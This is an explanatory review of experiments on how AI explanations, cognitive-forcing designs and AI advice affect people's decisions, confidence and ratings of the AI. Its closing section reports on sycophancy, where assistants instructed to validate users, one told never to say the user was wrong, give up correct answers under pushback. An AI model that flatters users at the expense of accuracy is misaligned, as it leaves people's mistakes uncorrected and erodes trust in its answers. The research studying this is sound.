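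Opinions also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues told participants the true fat content and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. Researchers often use such *proxy tasks* to test whether people understand an AI. This time, 62% preferred the AI that showed photographs. A company that ran only this test would have chosen the photographs, even though people preferred the ingredient list after making real decisions.

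Buçinca and colleagues had expected something like this because the proxy task forces people to study the explanation. When people make a real decision, they choose how much attention to give the explanation, and they tend to avoid mental effort. The follow-up study gave this idea some support. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Talking through the explanation may have made them think about it more.

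Bansal and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI's help was useful. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases agreed that it was, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. None of these differences came with a reliable gain in accuracy. The researchers did not plan this comparison of ratings in advance or test its statistical significance, but the pattern was the same in all three tasks.

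Trust can also mislead by affecting people's decisions. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with AI advice and gave some of them explanations. The explanations had two opposing effects on how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They directly reduced these mistakes, but they also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more such mistakes. Only the explanations were randomly assigned, so separating the two effects depends on the researchers' statistical model. The study still shows how an explanation can give people useful information while making them less cautious.

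### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these experiments were mostly highlighted words, rules or lists. Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any recommendation, which might make their explanations more useful or just more persuasive. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest the older results still hold for many decisions.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, reused much of the design from Marusich's earlier study with Alufaisan. They had 320 people predict either a person's income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave its own predictions and explained them in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. One group saw predictions without explanations.

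Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a written explanation, whether it was right or wrong. The if-then rules in the earlier experiment did not have this effect. Prose may be more convincing than rules, although the two experiments also used different models and partly different tasks. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations seemed to make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

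In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied a less artificial decision, which was whether to pass or reject each of 48 entries to an MIT Solve competition for health innovations. According to a seminar notice from UMass, 72 experts and 156 less specialised screeners made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation, and some also saw its reasons. The reasons made people more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve the quality of their decisions.

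Press reports in 2026 described a later version of this research using the term *productive overrides*, which are cases where a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), explanations suppressed these overrides, especially when the AI recommended rejection. Screeners who read the AI's reasons let through fewer weak entries but turned down more of the promising ones. Such a change can do harm even if overall accuracy stays the same, because judges can drop a weak entry at a later stage but may never see a rejected one again.

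Lane and colleagues found that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than with none, while Okoone reports an improvement only for recommendations without explanations. In both accounts, screeners did no better with explained recommendations than with unexplained ones. Okoone's measure of quality is agreement with a panel of four experts, so it doesn't show which innovations would have succeeded.

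Some decisions don't even have a panel to judge whether they were correct. Wang (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, studied 124 people who judged the political leaning of news with AI help. The odds that they changed their decision were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones, and the results suggest that explanations also increased their confidence and agreement with the AI. The AI sometimes disagreed with the publisher's overall label, but a single article can differ from its publisher, so accepting the AI's view was not necessarily a mistake.

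In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far an AI agent could influence experts. Fifty people with experience in causal inference analysed data with the agent and recommended a policy. At several points they faced two defensible choices, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that choice. On the analytical choices, participants went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Because both choices were defensible, following the agent was not overreliance. The trial had no group that received the agent's preference without its arguments, so it can't show how much the arguments contributed.

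### When explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation can help people catch an AI's mistakes only if they use it to check the advice, and many don't. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, 42% of the participants who saw explanations and described how they used the AI mentioned using the explanations, but only about 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) accidentally found evidence that people don't always read AI explanations closely. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. To test attention, the researchers included a hidden instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. The test was probably too harsh, because the case was easy and the AI had already agreed with everyone's first answer.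 Overall, participants answered correctly 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 72.3% afterwards, so they benefited from the advice without reading every explanation closely.

Skipping an AI's explanation can be sensible if checking it takes more effort than it is worth. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes five 2023 studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How much participants over-relied on the AI depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answer easier to check, and that many earlier explanations may have failed to reduce it because they didn't make checking easier.

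This could explain the contrasting results in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 27 people tried to complete abstract visual patterns. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either text written by a language model or a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

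Cohen and colleagues found a very different result when 80 people answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, higher than the AI's own score. People given explanations written by human experts, taken from Bansal's study, scored 55.5%.

Persuasion alone can't account for this gain, because people also did better when the AI was wrong. With the AI's explanations, they accepted 89% of its right answers, up from 62.5%, and found the right answer in 47.5% of the cases where it was wrong, up from 27.5%. Since the AI was right on six questions in ten, the first change added 16 percentage points to their accuracy and the second added 8. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

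Readers may find it easier to check an argument about a logic question against the question's text than to check a written description of a visual pattern against the picture. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the AI models they used. The LSAT experiment had only 20 people in each group. Its participants did better with explanations than with bare answers, but no group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether they did better than they would have alone.

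This time the ratings matched the results. People rated the AI's explanations of LSAT questions 4.40 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 3.70 for the experts'. They also rated the AI's explanations higher for understanding and trust, although the differences in trust could be due to chance. In another experiment, with visual patterns and 100 participants, people gave the highest ratings when they saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. This group was also the most accurate, at 60.5%, but not reliably more accurate than the other groups that had AI help.

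In that experiment, people given written explanations also seemed the least likely to correct the AI's mistakes. They did so 16% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. According to SmarterArticles, Cohen and colleagues called this a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. They dropped the phrase when they revised it and now report that the differences between the groups in correcting mistakes narrowly missed statistical significance.

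## Assistance that makes users think: better results, lower ratings

Many people don't check an AI's explanations closely, so some designers have changed how the AI gives advice, rather than what the advice contains, to make users do some of their own thinking. Such a design could improve users' decisions and still get worse ratings if users dislike the extra work.

### Thinking before accepting advice

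In medicine, *cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick judgement at the moment of decision. A doctor may have to go through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI advice. In one, people answered on their own before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button to request it.

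The task again involved photographs of meals. The 199 online workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. In two simpler designs, people saw the advice and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Other answers came from people working without AI. Each participant tried two designs.

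| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (out of 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

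Forcing users to think reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, these users still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Forcing also did not reliably improve accuracy over the whole task. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those would have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points by itself, but overall accuracy rose by only one. The averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. If both differences held for other AIs, forcing would raise accuracy by about seven points with an AI that was wrong half the time, and lower it by nearly three with one that was wrong a tenth of the time. This projection is rough because people would probably treat a better AI differently, but it suggests that forcing is most useful when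 the AI makes many mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings support this only weakly. People found the forcing designs more complex but did not find the task more difficult. The differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance, as could all the differences among the three forcing designs.

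The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse on the questions where the AI was wrong. This correlation doesn't show that forcing users to think caused both the better answers and the lower ratings. Someone who readily trusts computers may accept more wrong advice from any design and rate every design highly.

People who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, seemed to gain the most from the forcing designs but rated them lower than the simpler designs. Among those above the median on this trait, forcing raised the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance, although both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient. People who enjoyed effort trusted the forcing designs less than the simpler ones (3.56 compared with 3.89)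 and were less keen to use them. The other group's ratings did not reliably change.

Users' lower trust may have been partly justified. The question was about the AI's suggestions, not the design, and someone who catches more of an AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less. So this may be a less clear case of people disliking what helps them than it appears.

A later experiment also found a mismatch between what people liked and what seemed to help them, though the evidence is shaky. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, others had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and a third group did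 both. People overrelied on the AI less with the assumptions question than with the "what if" question, but found the "what if" question more helpful. Neither question reliably reduced overreliance compared with no question, and when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, accuracy was lowest with the assumptions question.

### A planning tool that improved writing but seemed less helpful

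A 2026 experiment on writing with AI shows a clearer conflict between ratings and results. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues tested an interface that made people plan before the AI wrote anything. *Metacognition* is thinking about one's own thinking, and a *scaffold* is a temporary support for it.

The researchers asked 297 American adults to write two briefs each. One was a proposal on whether a city should adopt a four-day week for its employees. The other advised a consulting firm's client on how to introduce hybrid work. Participants wrote with the help of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which appeared beside a document they could edit. They could earn a £20 bonus for each brief that ranked in the top five.

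For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants used the scaffold. After typing a request, they had to specify the message, the reader, what they wanted the reader to do, the main objective and the level of detail. They then saw options based on those answers, including ways to analyse the problem, a structure for the brief and points to consider. They could change any of these before the AI wrote a draft. The other 144 participants had the same chatbot and editor without these steps, though they could plan if they wanted to. Everyone wrote the second brief without the scaffold.

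GPT-5.4 scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as the clarity of the recommendation, the argument and the feasibility of the plan. In a first round, the scores partly depended on headings and layout, which differed between the groups, so Kewenig and colleagues removed the formatting before the final scoring.

| | First brief: scaffold | First brief: no scaffold | Second brief: scaffold earlier | Second brief: never had scaffold |
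|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.98 | 2.92 |
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 4.77 | – | – |

The scaffold raised scores on the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, a random brief written with it would score higher than a random brief written without it about 58% of the time. On the second brief, when nobody had the scaffold, people who had used it earlier still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, so their briefs would score higher about 56% of the time.

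These gains are small but may be underestimates. Human raters who scored 107 of the briefs saw larger differences, of 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second. These raters saw the original formatting, so better presentation may explain part of the gap. Neither set of scores measures whether the recommendations were right, since a brief can argue clearly for a four-day week that would turn out badly.

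The improvement on the second brief suggests that participants learned something about working with the AI. Without the scaffold, those who had used it wrote prompts with clearer goals and more defined steps, scoring 14.4 out of 39 on these features, compared with 11.1. But they wrote the second brief in the same session as the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasts for weeks.

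Three days later, 65% of those who had used the scaffold could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. For the second brief, the figures were 54% and 38%. Only 159 participants returned, and naming a topic is a very limited test of memory.

Yet the scaffold group rated the AI less helpful after the first brief and felt less in control of it. Its rating of 4.40 out of 5 was still very favourable, but a company choosing between the two versions by users' ratings would have dropped the scaffold.

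### Is the lower rating a mistake?

Kewenig and colleagues think people immediately notice the effort of planning but may never notice its benefit. The benefit appears only in the finished brief, and a writer can't compare that brief with the one she would have written without the scaffold. She may take the effort as a sign that the AI isn't helping much. A similar explanation has been given for why students in active physics classes felt they had learned less.

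Some indirect evidence suggests that participants did misjudge their work. The workload score in the table averages five questions, one of which asked how successful people felt they had been. Kewenig and colleagues do not report the answers to that question separately, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. The scaffold raised the average by about 0.75 points, or 3.7 points across the five questions. The other four questions account for 2.9 points, which leaves 0.8 for the success question. Because the workload score counts feeling less successful as a heavier load, the scaffold group must have rated their success about 0.8 points lower out of 10, even though their briefs were better on average.

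This estimate has no significance test, and effort may not be the only reason for the difference. Planning could also have raised participants' standards, because someone who has written down what a brief should achieve can more easily see where it falls short.

The helpfulness ratings are harder to call mistaken, because people can reasonably consider time and stress when they judge whether a tool helped. The first brief took over 11 minutes longer with the scaffold. Participants also felt more rushed (5.2 out of 10, compared with 4.2) and more stressed or annoyed (3.6, compared with 2.6). Some complained about having to specify everything at the start, and some found it hard to choose between goals without more expertise. An employee with several routine briefs to finish by the afternoon might sensibly prefer slightly worse ones that take 16 minutes each.

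The question was also ambiguous. It asked how helpful people found "the AI tool", and participants who did more of the planning themselves may have been right to give the AI less credit. The physics students, by contrast, rated how much they had learned, so a test could show they were wrong.

Whether the extra time is worth it depends on how long the benefit lasts. The scaffold group's second briefs were still better and took no longer than the other group's. If the improvement continued for ten briefs, the original 11 minutes would average just over a minute per brief. But participants rated the AI's helpfulness only after the first brief, when they had spent all the extra time and didn't yet know whether the planning would help them again.

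People may object to having to think, or just to the delay. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) compared how thinking and delay affect people's work. Its 398 participants each wrote an essay about the four-day week. Some worked without AI, and some had access from the start to a chatbot that would write text for them. Others began with a chatbot designed to guide them, and could use the text-writing one only after they had stated a position and supported it with an argument. A final group got access to the text-writing chatbot on a schedule copied from those participants, regardless of what they had written themselves.

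People who had to earn access reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot and spent longer on the essay. They then spent less time checking AI-written passages for errors without help, and the two groups' total times were not reliably different. They also checked the passages faster than the group that had only waited, and about as accurately. So early effort may save time later, and the delay alone doesn't seem to explain this. However, Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and about a third of that group submitted their essays before getting the second chatbot.

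*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that the value of added effort depended on what users were trying to do and where it interrupted their work. For example, someone working out an argument might welcome a question that would annoy someone correcting a date.

Researchers could test the explanation from Kewenig and colleagues by showing participants how their briefs compared with those written without the scaffold, then asking again how helpful the AI was. If ratings rose, people had probably overlooked the benefit, but if they stayed low, people may have thought the improvement wasn't worth the trouble.

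### An assistant that left more to infer and got better ratings

People don't always give lower ratings to an assistant that leaves them some of the work. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor four simulated drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery levels and wind speeds, and participants had to click on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Before each scene, participants received a briefing on either most of the coming problems or only a few.

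A voice assistant helped with the task. For half the participants, it named each problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. When it ran out of speaking time, it could only beep. For the others, the assistant took account of what they had learned in the briefing. If they already had reason to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, it might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to warn them about something else.

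Users of the assistant that said less about each problem caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for users of the other assistant, and they weren't simply clicking on more numbers. Nearly all the benefit came in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems. In those scenes, the rates were 86.0% and 74.5%. When users already knew about most of the problems, the difference was small enough to be chance.

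Ratings also favored the briefer assistant, which participants rated helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the fuller one. They did not find the task reliably more demanding or frustrating with either assistant.

One likely reason is that the extra thinking took very little time. After an incomplete alert, people's first click was correct 93% of the time. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after the alert ended than after a full one, but the incomplete alert was more than a second shorter, so they still responded sooner. In the writing experiment, by contrast, planning added minutes to the first brief.

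The benefits were probably also easier to notice. Das and colleagues never showed participants their scores, so people couldn't have based their ratings on them. But when the assistant mentioned a low battery, they could see at once on the screen that the number had become critical. One participant recalled that the assistant had "alert[ed] me to things I hadn't yet noticed". Participants also rated the assistant straight after each scene. Over 20 scenes, ratings of the briefer assistant stayed steady while those of the fuller one declined, perhaps because people gradually noticed how much it was missing.

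But the higher ratings may have had little to do with the thinking itself. The briefer assistant also chose more useful things to say. It warned people about 94% of the problems that their briefing had left out, compared with 38% for the fuller assistant. It also covered 83% of the problems that arose late in a scene, while the fuller assistant had used up its speaking time by then and mentioned none of them. The experiment can't separate the effect of leaving things out from the effect of choosing better warnings.

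Participants' comments suggest that people differ in how much they like filling the gaps. One enjoyed working out answers and felt accomplished, while another said that getting only part of an answer slowed them down. The higher ratings therefore show only that people may accept a little extra effort when the assistant gives them something useful in return, not that they enjoy it.

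## People's own estimates of how much AI helped them

A rating can reflect improvement only if the user can tell whether the assistant helped. She has to estimate how well she did with it and how well she would have done without it. The second estimate is harder because she never sees the work she would have produced alone. Several studies have asked people for estimates like these and measured their performance separately. The estimates and measurements can differ even on whether the AI helped.

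### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers working on software projects they had known for an average of five years. The study came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models.

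Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the developers' estimate would have been off by 22 percentage points. It is less clear what the trial implies about other programmers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, and estimates that a repeat could find that programmers using AI take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more.

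These people were experts, and they could run their code to see if it worked, but they couldn't compare the same task done with and without AI. A developer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI can't know that it would have taken her an hour and forty minutes alone. She may also judge time partly by effort, which would make two easy hours seem shorter, but this is a guess.

The trial measured speed, not decision quality. Slower work might have been better or more pleasant, and a developer could reasonably like a tool for either reason. The trial is relevant here because the developers made a specific claim about how much AI had helped them, and it was wrong.

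*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to update the result with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and had problems. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Forty-seven new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

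By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The experiment probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is likely larger than the measured one, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

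One way around the problem is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This comparison measures the gain from a better model, not from using AI at all.

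So the slowdown found in early 2025 may well be out of date. The misjudgement is a separate finding, because developers who are faster with AI could still misjudge how much faster they are.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them have grown. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported working three times as fast with AI. They typically said their work had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. They gave noticeably different answers to two questions that METR had meant to be roughly equivalent. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey doesn't represent technical workers in general.

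Workers may also overlook problems that their use of AI creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting gains from AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A developer notices the extra code she produces, but a colleague may be the one who spends extra hours checking it. The data have no comparison group, so AI may not be the only cause of these increases.

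### Wrong answers that raised confidence

Confidence in an answer is closer to decision quality than speed is, and researchers can compare it directly with whether the answer was right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) made this comparison at the Wharton School, using seven problems where the answer that comes to mind first is often wrong. In one well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

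In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. People consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

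People working alone solved 46% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, an average of about 51%. They were also more confident than people working alone, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident than the other chatbot users.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, went further by making the advice wrong almost every time. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. People seldom write about such details, so language models have little text to learn them from. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always gave a made-up answer. In the first of five experiments, participants could query the model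 live. In the others, they saw one of three answers the researchers had saved from it earlier. Participants could always reply that they didn't know.

In the three experiments that measured accuracy, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Only one of the three also measured confidence, and the table is based on that one.

| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Confidence without AI (out of 100) | Confidence with AI (out of 100) |
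|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems, AI right about half the time (Shaw and Nave) | 46% | 51% | 65 | 77 |
| Film details, AI almost always wrong (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 28% | 10% | 30 | 76 |

In the first row, accuracy rose slightly and confidence rose about twice as much. In the second, accuracy fell while confidence rose. Without AI, people answering the film questions estimated their performance very well, with an average confidence of 30 and an accuracy of 28%. With AI, they were about as confident as the people in the first row but got only a tenth of the questions right.

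AI access also nearly stopped people from admitting they didn't know an answer. In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the film questions, compared with 3% for those who could ask for advice. When the advice appeared without being requested, "I don't know" fell from 35% of responses to 1%, and correct answers fell from 27% to 7%, so wrong answers must have risen from 38% to 92%. Some people who answered wrongly with the AI would therefore have answered correctly without it.

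The rise in wrong answers is arguably worse than the fall in right ones. Someone who knows she doesn't have the answer can look it up, ask a friend or put off the decision, but someone who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to.

### How a guess comes to feel like knowledge

Suppose a woman tries to recall the colour of the turtle. Without AI, she can't remember it and realises she should say that she doesn't know. With AI, she soon has a fluent sentence that names a colour. Now that she has an answer, she no longer feels that she doesn't know, although she has learned nothing true about the turtle. She has no memory to check the sentence against, and a wrong colour is as easy to read as the right one. She enters the answer, and nobody tells her that it was wrong, so she has no reason to think less of it or of the assistant.

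Marcoccia and colleagues similarly suggest that people apply a looser standard for what counts as knowing something when a fluent answer is available. They cite earlier research in which searching the internet made people overrate how well they could explain things. But a search often turns up sources that disagree, which might make someone pause, while a chatbot usually gives a single answer.

But the results also have a simpler explanation. If a participant believes that AI is right about three quarters of the time, she should be about 75% confident in an answer she copied from it, and she has no reason to reply that she doesn't know. Her mistake would then be to assume that AI is as good at film details as at other things, and the feeling of knowing would have little to do with that mistake. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. Asking participants how often they thought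 the AI was right about these particular films would help to do so.

Either way, the error persists because nothing in the conversation reveals it, as with the undergraduates who got no feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

### What misleading advice can show about ordinary use

Researchers make an AI wrong on purpose because, when its advice is good, it is hard to tell whether people are judging it or just accepting it. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore shows how people respond to bad advice, but doesn't measure how often they get it in ordinary use. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models were often right, though all of them failed the hardest question.

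Shaw and Nave's design allows a rough estimate for better assistants. Compared with working alone, having a chatbot that was right added 25 percentage points to accuracy, and having one that was wrong cost 14. If people treated every assistant in the same way, then

change in accuracy = 25 × share of advice that is right − 14 × share that is wrong

The gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, accuracy would rise from 46% to about 69%, and people who surrendered to it would be much better off.

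Their confidence, which averaged 77 in the experiment, would also be closer to the truth. But they might still not know which answers to doubt. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants for their confidence after every problem, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. As assistants improve, users may be right that AI generally helps them and still be unable to identify the occasions when it didn't.

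Advice can also be good overall but leave something out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. They could see advice from GPT-4, but the researchers had secretly removed one important step from it. In the first experiment, 200 people chose whether to look at the advice. Plans written with it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. But only 15% of the plans written with advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of the others. People who wanted advice may have been different to begin with, so the advice may not fully explain these differences.

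In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some of 300 people to get advice. Those who got it became more confident in both the AI and their own planning. Some of that confidence in the AI may have been deserved, if the advice made their plans more complete. But people can't tell what is missing from a plan by seeing that it is long and tidy.

Colombatto and colleagues also argue that AI advice disrupts people's sense of how well they are doing, but their evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, people who took advice wrote slightly less complete plans if they had felt more confident beforehand, but confidence had no clear relation to completeness among people who declined the advice either.

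### When people should be better judges

If errors persist because nobody points them out, quick feedback should help. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants were told after each problem whether they had got it right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without feedback or payment. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% versus 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

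Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the problems when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% when they worked without it. Across all the problems where they had the chatbot, they solved 63%. A chatbot that was right half the time therefore gave these more careful people no measurable benefit, yet participants across the whole experiment felt more confident when they had it.

Participants in this experiment received both feedback and payment, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Payment alone had a smaller effect on the film questions. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16% in one experiment and from 7% to 14% in another. In the experiment that measured confidence, payment did not reliably make people with AI less confident. Feedback without payment clearly changed the ratings in Jones and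 colleagues' experiments.

Answers that are easy to check should also lead to better judgements, but only if people check them. Anyone can test the answer of 10 cents for the ball by adding up the prices, which come to $1.20 instead of $1.10. Yet people in the first Wharton experiment followed wrong answers to problems like this four times out of five.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. Shaw and Nave found that people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. But intelligence is different from knowing a subject, and METR's developers knew their subject very well. Expertise may help a programmer notice faults in an AI's code but not help her estimate how long the job would have taken without AI.

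People's confidence does give some indication of whether their answers are right. In the third Wharton experiment, the odds of an answer being right were 22% higher for every 10 points of added confidence. At that rate, if answers given with a confidence of 60 were right half the time, those given with a confidence of 90 would be right about 65% of the time.

Feedback shows a user how she did but not how she would have done alone, which further limits its use for estimating improvement. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers, hoping their answers will be more grounded, but it has not yet tested this.

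Knowing about the problem may help. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. METR leans towards thinking that they adjusted their estimates with the earlier trial in mind, though they may have adjusted too far, or AI may help less with their work. One of the trial's 16 developers, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, thinks people will misread the trial in several ways, but accepts that it is a reason to be less sure that feeling faster with AI now means being faster.

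## Assistants that agree with the user: approval and its effects

People may rate an assistant highly because they can't tell how little it helped, or because it agreed with them. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. It could raise satisfaction without improving decisions, since a sycophantic assistant pleases people but leaves their mistakes uncorrected. Researchers have tested this by giving people assistants that differ mainly in how readily they agree, and comparing the ratings with what people then believed, wrote or intended to do.

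### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing only its instructions. They told the *objective* version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. They told two sycophantic versions to validate the user, one mildly and the other strongly, and told the strong version never to say the user was wrong. The *baseline* version had none of these instructions.

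Before involving any users, the researchers ran standard tests on the four versions. All four did about equally well on ordinary exam questions. In another test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer after the model had replied. The objective version still had the right answer at the end 82% of the time, compared with 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. The researchers also described the same quarrel from each person's side and counted how often a version told both people that they were not to blame.

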